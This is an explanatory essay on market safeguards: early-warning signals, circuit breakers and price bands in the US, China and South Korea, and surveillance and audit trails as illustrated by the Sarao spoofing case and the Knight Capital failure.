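If *a* is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance is left after five periods. If *a* rises to 0.9, 59% is left, and the variance is about four times as large even though the shocks are no bigger. Successive observations also become more alike, because each deviation lasts longer. An observer can therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive observations without knowing how the system works internally.

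It is hard to test whether these signs predict collapses. Researchers often take a famous collapse and check whether the signs came before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, object that this confuses how often the signs precede a collapse with how likely a collapse is once they appear. A rise in variance could precede most collapses and still usually be a false alarm.

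They also found that selecting only systems known to have collapsed can create the warning signs. They simulated systems in which conditions stayed the same and a collapse could happen only by chance, then kept the runs that had collapsed. Variance and correlation rose before the collapse more often in these runs than in the simulations as a whole. A chance collapse usually needs a series of shocks in the same direction, which looks much like a slow recovery. The same objection applies to judging VPIN by its rise on 6 May. Counting alarms over all the ordinary days as well, as Andersen and Bondarenko did, avoids this problem.

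Several kinds of collapse give no such sign in advance. A large outside shock can overturn a system that had been recovering normally, as might happen if someone suddenly planted a harmful instruction among AI agents. A run of small shocks can also, by chance, push a stable system into collapse. In both cases, the system does not gradually lose resilience in a way that monitoring could detect. Hastings and Wysham (2010) showed in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* that systems with complicated fluctuations of their own may also shift without these signs.

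A system may also approach its tipping point too quickly for rising variance to give a warning. Each estimate of variance takes many observations, and detecting a rise takes several estimates. If conditions deteriorate within a few recovery times, the system collapses before the trend is clear. Stop orders can cause a similar problem, because past price movements may not show how much selling a further small fall would trigger.

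The evidence from markets is mixed. Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied major stock-market crashes and found that variability rose beforehand but recovery from disturbances did not slow down. This suggests that crashes are not critical transitions, though rising variability could still signal systemic risk. Variability can also rise because more news is arriving, so it is an ambiguous warning on its own.

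On 6 May the exchange could see the loss of buyers directly in its order book, so it didn't need indirect signs like variance or VPIN. An outsider with only a list of past trades had no direct measure of that loss.

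## Do circuit breakers calm markets or unsettle them?

Trading data gave no dependable warning of the 2010 crash, so markets still rely on a cruder safeguard. A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading once a price has moved past a set limit. The pause takes effect almost instantly, but part of the fall has already happened by then. Exchanges hope the pause will give buyers time to arrive. Critics argue that traders who see a halt coming will sell sooner, while they still can, which makes the halt more likely.

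### Halting the whole market

The first circuit breakers followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that extreme selling stops markets anyway, and that planned pauses were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". From 1988, US stock markets had to close for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the time), and for two hours if it fell 400.

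Choosing the right level proved hard, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group consisted of the US stock exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

By October 1997 the triggers were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. On the 27th the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m., and the market closed for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. Share prices had risen so much since 1988 that the first trigger was now a fall of only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. SEC staff found little sign that the market had run short of buyers. The general view afterwards was that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of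 closure for the day may have added to the selling.

In 1998 the exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 2010. The current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, use falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from its previous close. A computer checks the index every second. At 7% or 13%, all US trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes, but each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. At 20%, the market closes for the day. After a 15-minute halt, each share reopens with an auction on its main exchange, and other venues wait for that auction.

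### Price bands for single shares

A circuit breaker tied to an index can't protect individual shares, and in 2010 some shares traded for a cent while the index fell by less than 10%. From June 2010, exchanges therefore paused trading in any large company's shares when the price moved by 10% within five minutes. This breaker responded to completed trades, so one mistaken trade could trigger it.

In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with "limit up-limit down", a system of moving price bands. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how it worked in its first years:

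1. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It updates only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%.
2. The bands lie 5% either side of the reference price for large companies and the busiest funds, and 10% for most other securities. They were twice as wide at the start and end of the day.
3. No venue may trade outside the bands. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower band, while buyers are bidding less than that, a 15-second countdown begins. The same happens in reverse at the upper band.
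4. If buyers take all the offers at the band, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on. Otherwise it stops on every venue for at least five minutes and resumes with an auction.

Suppose a large company's share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes. If the cheapest offer drops to $95 and the best bid is $94.80, nobody can trade at $94.80, and buyers have 15 seconds to accept the offers at $95.

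| | Market-wide halt | Price band |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Previous day's close of the S&P 500 | Average over the last five minutes |
| Trigger | Fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Usually a move of 5% or 10% that lasts 15 seconds |
| Pause | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | At least five minutes |
| Reopening | Auction on each share's main exchange | Auction on the share's main exchange |

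The two designs also respond to different kinds of fall. A share that falls by 1% every five minutes could lose a fifth of its value in under two hours without reaching its band, because the reference price falls with it. The market-wide breaker compares prices with a fixed point, so it responds to a slow fall, but only if the whole market is falling.

The 15-second countdown is a quick second check on the first alarm, and it seems to work. Moise and Flaherty report that most countdowns ended without a pause. Compared with the 2010 breakers, the bands produced fewer pauses per day in large companies and heavily traded funds. In smaller securities, though, pauses became more frequent, and countdowns and pauses occurred on every day in the study.

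### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide breaker first triggered in March 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 led to four halts in eight trading days, all at the 7% threshold. The figures for falls come from the Working Group's report and measure the S&P 500 against its previous close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
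| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading in time. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening auction in January. Quoted prices became steadier soon after trading resumed.

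The mechanical part of this verdict is convincing, except that index futures kept trading for about a minute after each stock-market halt. CME Group heard of each halt on a conference call and then had to stop the futures by hand. Over the four days, traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during these delays.

The claim that the halts calmed the market is weaker. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are normally most erratic, so prices would probably have steadied later in the morning anyway. The report is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its main analysis finds that share quotes became about as steady as on other turbulent days that spring, but its conclusions put them at the much calmer level of January.

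On 16 March the index crossed the trigger one second after the opening, before most of its shares had opened on their main exchange, so the halt can hardly have interrupted a panic that built up during that day's trading. It may still have helped by giving traders time to deal with the weekend's news.

The halt of 18 March is the best test because it came in the middle of the day, after a gradual fall. SEC staff had argued after 1997 that exchanges should reserve halts for falls that threaten to exhaust liquidity. Just before this halt, most types of share had about as many orders at the best available price as in January. That is only weak evidence that the halt was unnecessary, because in 2010 orders at the best price looked normal while orders at lower prices were disappearing. After the halt, the index fell further, then recovered nearly half of its loss by the close. The recovery came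 too late in the afternoon to credit confidently to a 15-minute pause.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, the market-wide breaker arguably should have triggered but did not. Fears about China's economy had set off heavy selling, and the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% within five minutes of the opening. But the official index fell only 5.2%, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

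The index used the last price from each share's main exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. At current prices from all venues, the fund's holdings had fallen by 8%, enough to trigger a halt. A breaker with the right limit can therefore miss an event because its data are out of date.

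One remedy would be to tie the breaker to a fund or futures contract that trades continuously. The Working Group considered this in 2021 and rejected it because a temporary shortage of buyers in that one product could then halt the whole market. It accepted the risk that the breaker would trigger late in order to avoid such false triggers.

Single securities had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 pauses under the price bands. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mainly funds whose shares trade like a company's. Only 327 of these products were paused, more than three times each on average. One fund was paused 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

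Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined what the paused funds had in common. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that lost the most buy and sell orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. These patterns suggest that many pauses were responses to a real shortage of liquidity. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, so one market-wide shock produced hundreds of separate pauses.

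It is unclear whether the pauses helped. FactSet, a financial data company, highlighted the SEC staff's finding that 60% of them, about 770, came while prices were rising from their lows. Those pauses interrupted a recovery, so at most about 510 could have interrupted a fall.

The rules made some of these pauses likely. After a pause, the reopening price becomes the new reference price. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $100 a share reopens at $70 in the first few minutes of the day, when the bands are 10% wide. Nobody can then pay more than $77 for it until the reference price moves up. If buyers keep bidding above the band, another pause follows.

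Three funds that track the S&P 500 allow a rough comparison. They hold nearly the same shares, so news about those shares should affect them equally. The SEC's analysis found that two of them followed the futures price fairly closely that morning, while the third, iShares' fund, departed from it sharply and paused twice. Between those pauses, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell iShares' fund was more than 250 times its usual size. The gap also widened for the other two funds, but only to about six times its usual size. A real problem with iShares' fund probably triggered the first pause, but the pause didn't solve it.

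Exchanges did not have to coordinate how they reopened trading, and ICI, the fund industry's trade body, thought this might have added to the volatility. Some later evidence also suggests that reopening rules matter. In March 2020, some exchanges limited how far a fund's reopening price could move, and extended the auction if orders still didn't match. The Working Group found that funds on these exchanges were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds on an exchange without the rule, though the funds may also have differed in other ways.

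### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a stock-market crash the previous summer. It used the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in either direction from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. Individual shares already had daily price limits of 10%.

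On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, weak manufacturing figures set off heavy selling. The index reached the 5% limit at about 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within about six minutes the index reached the 7% limit, which closed the market.

On Thursday 7 January, China's central bank set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan, which investors took as a bad sign for the economy. The index hit the 5% limit about 12 minutes after the opening. After the pause, it reached 7% within a minute or two, so investors could trade for only roughly a quarter of an hour that day. That evening, the securities regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. It said the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good, and referred to a magnet effect.

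The Chinese design repeated the main fault of the American one of 1997. Both put a short pause just below a limit that would end trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to do so at once. The Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the current US triggers of 7% and 13%.

It is tempting to treat the speed of the second falls as proof of a magnet effect. A rough calculation shows how unusual they were. If a price moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, the probability that it drops by at least *d* within a given time is about

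2 × Φ(−*d*/*σ*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of its change over that time and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Suppose that the index had a daily standard deviation of 4%, which is very high. Over six minutes of a four-hour trading day, *σ* would be about 0.63%, and the chance of another two-point fall would be less than one in 500.

But news and orders had also built up during the pause. If prices on reopening reflected 21 minutes of change instead of six, the chance rises to about 9%. The market may also have been more volatile than 4% a day. So pent-up selling could explain much of what happened without any rush to beat the second limit. The breaker would have partly caused that pent-up selling, but this is different from a magnet effect.

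After the suspension, the index closed about 5% down on 11 January and 6% down on 26 January, short of a 7% loss on both days. This mildly suggests that the breaker contributed to the earlier closures, since under the old rules the same falls would have paused the market and might well have gone on to close it. But two days are too few to show that the breaker caused those closures. Share prices also continued to decline after the suspension.

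### Why might a limit attract prices?

An approaching trading halt may speed prices towards the limit, which is known as the magnet effect. The simplest explanation is that people who might have sold later sell now because they may not be able to later. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, worked out a subtler mechanism that doesn't require panic.

Their model has two kinds of investor, one more willing to hold shares than the other. The more willing investors borrow from the others to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares and repay part of the debt whenever the price drops. They can't do this during a trading halt, so if bad news arrives then, their losses could exceed everything they own.

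The borrowers therefore have to repay their loans before the market closes, so they sell shares to the less willing investors, who will buy them only at a lower price. While the market is open, the price reflects both groups' views, but at the moment of the halt it depends on the less willing group. The price can change a lot even if that group is small.

Investors foresee this, so the price starts to drop before the halt, and it drops further the likelier a halt becomes. A simplified example shows how this magnifies news. Suppose that a share is worth $95 if trading continues and $92 if it stops, and that the chance of a halt is 10%. Its price is then about

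0.9 × $95 + 0.1 × $92 = $94.70.

Now some bad news lowers both values by $1 and raises the chance of a halt to 50%. The new price is

0.5 × $94 + 0.5 × $91 = $92.50.

News worth $1 has moved the price by $2.20. Larger price moves bring the limit closer, which raises the chance of a halt again.

Chen and his co-authors then looked for these patterns in US stock-index futures. As the model predicts, when prices approached the trigger, volatility rose, large falls became more common relative to large rises, and trading increased. In the model, breakers can leave investors better off overall if much of the trading they prevent is irrational speculation, but they do harm if people mainly trade to share risks.

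The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, has reported evidence against a magnet effect, and so have some researchers who studied China. The Working Group also found no support for a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On the days with halts, prices fell past 7% after reopening, which suggested to the group that they were not heading for that level in particular.

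The group's observations would rule out a very strong magnet effect, in which every 6% fall reaches 7%, but not a moderate one. A magnet effect means that prices move faster as they approach a limit. Prices can speed up without reaching the limit, and they can keep falling after a halt for other reasons.

Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results:

- **Normal acceleration.** Volatility tends to rise in falling markets even without a breaker. A researcher who compares behaviour near the limit with behaviour on quiet days will find a magnet effect too easily. One who controls for the size and speed of the fall may remove part of a real effect, since a magnet would also make the fall larger and faster.
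- **Length of the halt.** In the main version of Chen and his co-authors' model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day. Borrowers have much less to fear from a 15-minute pause, so the effect should be weaker at America's 7% trigger than at China's.
- **Other rules.** Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them, which would have discouraged people from buying during a fall. Chinese data may therefore reflect this rule as well as the breaker.
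- **Few events.** From the start of the price bands in 2013 until the Working Group's review, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The full Chinese record contains two days with halts.

The exchanges and their trade body also have an interest in defending rules they designed. However, one member of the group had served on an SEC advisory subcommittee that in 2016 recommended raising the first US trigger to 10%, citing China as a reason. After March 2020, this member agreed that the increase was unnecessary.

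There is enough evidence to consider a magnet effect plausible and to say that some designs make it more likely, but not enough to estimate its size, especially for the short US halts.

### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has recently provided far more data. On 6 November 2026, three minutes after its main stock market opened, a fall of more than 8% halted trading for 20 minutes. This was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

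Korea also has a milder breaker called a sidecar. If futures on the main index, the KOSPI, move by at least 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends orders from trading programs in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary investors can still trade, and the futures market stays open to everyone. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 of these suspensions on the main market by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the financial crisis. More followed, including one on 23 November, the second in two trading sessions (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

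One reason for the high count is that the 5% limit dates from 2001 and does not adjust for volatility. Under the same random-price formula as before, a market with a daily standard deviation of 1% would fall by 5% during the day less than once in a million days. With a standard deviation of 3%, it would do so on about one day in ten. Real prices have more extreme moves than the formula allows for, but the comparison shows that a fixed limit can change from a rare alarm into a routine one. A control chart avoids this by computing its band from the baseline, though a chart that keeps adjusting to turbulence may stop flagging it.

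Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports complaints that investors hurry to place orders as prices near the limit, and that orders pile up during the suspension and then flood in. These are the two effects that are hard to separate in the Chinese case, and Lee gives no data on how common either is. A sidecar is meant to stop trading programs from carrying a sudden move in futures over into shares, and the number of full halts is weak evidence of whether it does. As a predictor of full halts, it would have a poor record. By the end of July there had been 43 suspensions on the main market and at most nine full halts, so no more than about one suspension in five can have preceded a halt.

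Two episodes show how differently prices can behave after a full halt. On 28 July the KOSPI fell by 8% and trading stopped at 10:14 a.m. About 45 minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 8.59%, so the fall had slowed. But Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that it closed 10.84% down and triggered another halt the next day. By late November the index was about 30% below its close on 28 July.

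In the second episode, the KOSDAQ, a market for smaller companies, had a sidecar and a full halt on 15 October and closed more than 7% down. By the next afternoon it had risen 5.27%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026), and had recovered well over half of the loss. The rise was fast enough to trigger another sidecar, this time for buy orders.

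### What counts as a false alarm?

For a smoke detector, someone can check whether there was a fire. A breaker changes the market it is monitoring, so nobody sees what prices would have done if trading had continued. Later prices don't settle the matter, because each outcome has two readings:

| After the halt | If the halt was useful | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prices recover | The pause gave buyers time to arrive | The shortage of buyers would have ended anyway |
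| Prices keep falling | Traders had time to absorb real news | The pause only delayed a justified fall |

Moise and Flaherty ran into this difficulty with the price bands. They found that prices tended to return to their pre-pause bands after trading resumed, and inferred that some pauses had responded to temporary gaps in liquidity rather than to news. A pause ought to help in those cases, since a patient buyer could fill the gap, but trading might also have recovered within a minute without one.

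Another way to judge a halt is by what the exchange knew when the halt began. The SEC staff's standard after 1997 was whether liquidity was close to running out, which doesn't depend on later prices. By that standard, the 1997 halts were false alarms, the halt of 18 March 2020 was doubtful, and many of the fund pauses of August 2015 were justified when they began. The standard can't show whether a justified halt did any good, and applying it requires a better measure of liquidity than the orders nearest the current price.

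Comparisons with securities that had no breaker are more informative. The exchanges introduced the price bands for large companies and busy funds first, and during this phase the number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of trades at obviously wrong prices, fell significantly. Moise and Flaherty found that cancelled trades also fell in the smaller securities, which did not yet have bands, so the drop was not clear evidence that the bands worked. Once every security had them, cancelled trades were more common than under the 2010 breakers.

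Needlessly pausing a single security does less harm than needlessly halting the whole market, because investors can often trade a similar fund in the meantime. Milder responses may do even less harm. Lee reports that in Hong Kong, a sharp move in a major share triggers five minutes of trading within a fixed price range instead of a halt.

Exchanges could test price bands by randomly assigning slightly different bands to similar shares, then comparing how often prices reversed, how quickly liquidity returned and whether trading sped up near the limit. A market-wide halt is harder to study because no similar market keeps trading under the same conditions for comparison.

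## What does market surveillance catch, and how late?

A circuit breaker responds to a price move, regardless of who caused it or why. Market surveillance searches trading records for manipulation, errors and disorder, and tries to establish who did what, which takes far longer. In the best-documented cases, a person or a system raised an alarm early, sometimes before any harm had occurred, and most of the delay came after the alarm.

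### From an order to a court case

Surveillance needs a record of orders as well as trades, because some manipulation works through orders that never trade. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) against Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom prosecutors accused of contributing to the 2010 crash, describes an example from March 2014. Sarao placed an order to buy 2,000 E-mini futures contracts, which made demand look strong. Within a fifth of a second he offered 169 contracts for sale at a slightly higher price. He sold 20 of them and cancelled the large order less than a second later. Then he placed another order to buy 2,000, sold the other 149 contracts within a millisecond and cancelled the new order too.

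A list of trades would show only that someone had sold 169 contracts. If the records also include orders, a computer can search for a large order on one side of the market, a trade on the other and a quick cancellation of the large order.

The search works only if the records show that the same person placed both orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, every order carried a code for the trader who entered it. Linking orders is harder when a customer uses several brokers or an order passes through several venues. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the US database for shares and share options links them. Each firm that handles an order reports it with an identifier, and the database links these identifiers to trace the order from the first instruction to the trade or cancellation. A separate code links one customer's orders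 across different brokers.

Some tests run live, so exchange staff can contact a broker while the trading continues. Others run overnight or later because they need records from many venues. US brokers have until the next morning to report their share orders to the database, so it can't support live alerts. When a test raises an alert, an analyst may close it, ask the broker for an explanation or pass the case to investigators, who may eventually take it to court.

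Trading firms do part of this surveillance themselves, because regulators expect them to look for suspicious trading by their own staff and customers. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, once fined Citigroup's London trading firm for gaps in its surveillance.

Proving manipulation usually requires evidence that outside observers don't have. Honest trading firms also cancel many orders, so a prosecutor has to show that the trader never meant to trade. Sarao's behaviour in the market was enough to raise suspicion, but the case against him also relied on private records. In emails, he had asked a software company for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw his orders when the market came near them. One broker's records also showed that he used one program for over 99% of the suspect orders and almost always a different one for his other orders.

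### How many alerts are false?

FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, runs hundreds of surveillance tests on up to 600 billion transactions a day, according to its *Technology* page. According to the SEC, its database received 154 trillion records of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. If the tests wrongly flagged one record in a billion, they would produce about 600 false alerts a day.

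FINRA's page does not give the number of alerts, the share that lead to action or a false-alarm rate. Processing volume measures how much a regulator examines, so readers cannot use it to judge how often the alerts are right.

In November 2023, brokers had to start reporting their trades in foreign governments' dollar bonds, and FINRA set up tests for late or inaccurate reports. FINRA's *Expanding Rapid Remediation* reports that the number of alerts fell by 78% within a few months after FINRA contacted the firms concerned. The drop suggests that most of the original alerts pointed to real mistakes, which the firms then corrected, but a late report is much easier to confirm than manipulation.

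Even a published false-alarm rate for manipulation would be hard to interpret. An analyst may close an alert because the evidence is thin or the trader's explanation sounds plausible, but neither proves the trader's innocence. Two exchanges questioned Sarao in 2010 and received innocent explanations. Anyone counting false alarms at the end of that year might well have included those alerts.

FINRA's chief executive said in October 2025 that the organization was using AI extensively in surveillance, as Jarvis reported in *FINRA Incorporates AI Into Surveillance, Risk Reviews* (2025). This does not show whether AI makes surveillance more accurate. Judging that would require the AI's rates of false alarms and missed cases, measured on trading data that its developers had not used to build it.

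### Five years to charge one trader

The official inquiry into the 2010 crash published preliminary findings after 12 days and its explanation after almost five months. Sarao was arrested nearly five years after the crash. The report dates come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and the arrest date comes from the two US cases against Sarao.

| Date | Days after the crash | Event |
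|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | 12 | Preliminary report |
| 30 September 2010 | 147 | Final report |
| 18 February 2011 | 288 | Advisory committee's recommendations |
| 29 May 2014 | 1,484 | Sarao answers questions from the FCA, which had asked on the CFTC's behalf |
| 11 February 2015 | 1,742 | Prosecutors file a secret criminal complaint |
| 21 April 2015 | 1,811 | British police arrest Sarao |

Regulators introduced the first trading pauses for single shares in June 2010, before the final report on the crash and while its cause was still uncertain. They can introduce a safeguard that limits damage before anyone has a full explanation, but they need one to bring a case against a particular trader.

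Sarao's main technique was layering. A program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, but the orders stayed too far from the market to trade. On the day of the crash he kept five, later six, orders of 600 contracts each in the order book from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., New York time. In a sample that investigators' consultants analysed, the average order was for seven contracts. His program changed or replaced the large orders more than 19,000 times, and none of them traded. They made up 20% to 29% of all the E-mini contracts on offer.

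Sarao would have stood out in a simple count of order modifications. If a contract is counted each time its order changes, he modified more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million. Two days earlier, he made about 42% of the market's modifications, counted the same way. The consultants calculated these figures already knowing whom to look for, but an exchange could have ranked all its traders this way every day.

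The Chicago exchange first contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders that he entered and cancelled before the market opened. On 23 March 2010 it warned his broker that he had generated 1,613 error messages in five minutes, apparently because other traders were trying to accept orders he had already cancelled. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was using an automated program and deleting huge numbers of orders. Eight days after the warning, Sarao apologised and said he had only been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, the exchange reminded him that orders entered before the opening had to be genuine.

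In July 2010 the German exchange Eurex asked whether he entered and deleted his orders automatically. He replied that he did it all by hand.

The detection delay was fairly short. Sarao had asked for the software in June 2009, and the exchange warned his broker about nine months later. The response took another five years, during which he kept trading. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleged that he was still spoofing when the CFTC filed it in April 2015, and that he had made about $40 million in profits from E-mini trading.

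The delay may be partly because nobody put the warnings together. Sarao traded through four brokers in turn between 2010 and 2014, and each exchange or broker that questioned him had only some of the evidence. For example, a broker's staff saw the automated program a few months before Eurex heard that he traded by hand.

Bloomberg reported that Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, thought regulators might have missed Sarao because they weren't looking at the right data. Kirilenko's study of the crash tracked how many contracts each group of traders held, which an order that never trades doesn't change.

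US law bars the CFTC from disclosing the codes that identify traders. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* argues that outside researchers could therefore work out how the crash had happened but not pursue individuals. It also suggests that regulators were too satisfied with blaming the mutual fund, because other explanations reflected badly on market rules they oversaw. This is speculation about motives, but an accepted explanation tends to reduce the pressure to look for another.

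According to the law firm Hagens Berman, the case finally resulted from a tip by its client, an anonymous whistleblower who had spent hundreds of hours analysing trading data and other information. The firm had an interest in publicising its client's role. When the CFTC (2015) announced the charges, it thanked the exchange and several government bodies but did not mention a whistleblower. If the firm's account is right, someone outside the regulator recognised a pattern that official surveillance had failed to turn into a case.

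Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The Department of Justice said his explanations had improved its understanding of similar spoofing, so an insider helped outsiders recognise the behaviour elsewhere.

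It is doubtful that Sarao caused the crash. His layering stopped about five minutes before the futures price reached its low, although he placed other large orders until about 2:45. A study by Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and two professors found that he probably didn't cause the crash and couldn't have (reported in Fortune, 2016). Consultants to the prosecution examined almost 400 of his trading days and found layering on about 63% of them. Only one of those days had a flash crash. An alarm that correctly identified layering every time could therefore still have been nearly useless as a warning of a crash.

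### A database of every order

In 2010 US regulators had no single record of share trading. To follow an order from one venue to another, they had to merge records in different formats, which was slow and prone to error. Their main system for requesting data from brokers covered only completed trades, so it left out the cancellations that reveal spoofing.

In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, which records every order in US shares and share options, along with any resulting trade, change or cancellation. They finished it in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. It would probably have made the share-market part of the 2010 inquiry much quicker. But it doesn't include futures, so it would not have recorded Sarao's E-mini orders or the mutual fund's sale.

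The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Costs rose partly because there were 154 trillion records in 2024, more than ten times the number in the original plan. The 2025 budget was about $1.60 per million records at the 2024 volume. The 2026 budget was about $156 million, after savings that the SEC put at up to $94.1 million, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026).

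Who should pay is also in dispute. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* says that brokers and their customers bear most of the cost but have no say in how the system runs, while the SEC uses the data and has no incentive to economise. SIFMA is the brokers' trade body, so its members would gain from paying less, but the SEC does use a system that others mostly pay for. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026, and opponents went back to court about a week later.

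The privacy dispute has had more effect on surveillance itself. The original plan required the database to hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, another trade group, argued that collecting this information violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers in 2020 and for the names and addresses of individual Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the exemption to foreigners and companies and allowed the operators to delete the personal details they already held.

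Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers by a code, but to find out who the customer is they have to ask a broker. Brokers have ten business days to answer a request through the older data system. This compromise is reasonable for an investigation that will take months anyway, but the delay would be a serious handicap in an emergency. Requesting identities from brokers also doesn't remove the privacy risk. One critic told the SEC that a single reply through the older system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

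In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole CAT. It asked whether regulators need the system at all, whether other records could replace parts of it, and whether to abolish it in favour of something new.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, received warnings about its software from its own computers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Better records would not have saved it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. After a later change, the program no longer tracked how much of a customer's order it had filled, so once it started it would keep sending orders.

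Knight began using the new code on 1 August. At 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff an error message that named the old program. It had sent 97 of these emails by the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

In the next 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program then started on those servers too.

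Outsiders could see some of the effects. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the best check would have been to compare the orders leaving the system with the customer orders entering it, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no such check. It requires no knowledge of the code and could have stopped the orders automatically.

Citigroup had more safeguards when one of its London traders mistyped an order on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

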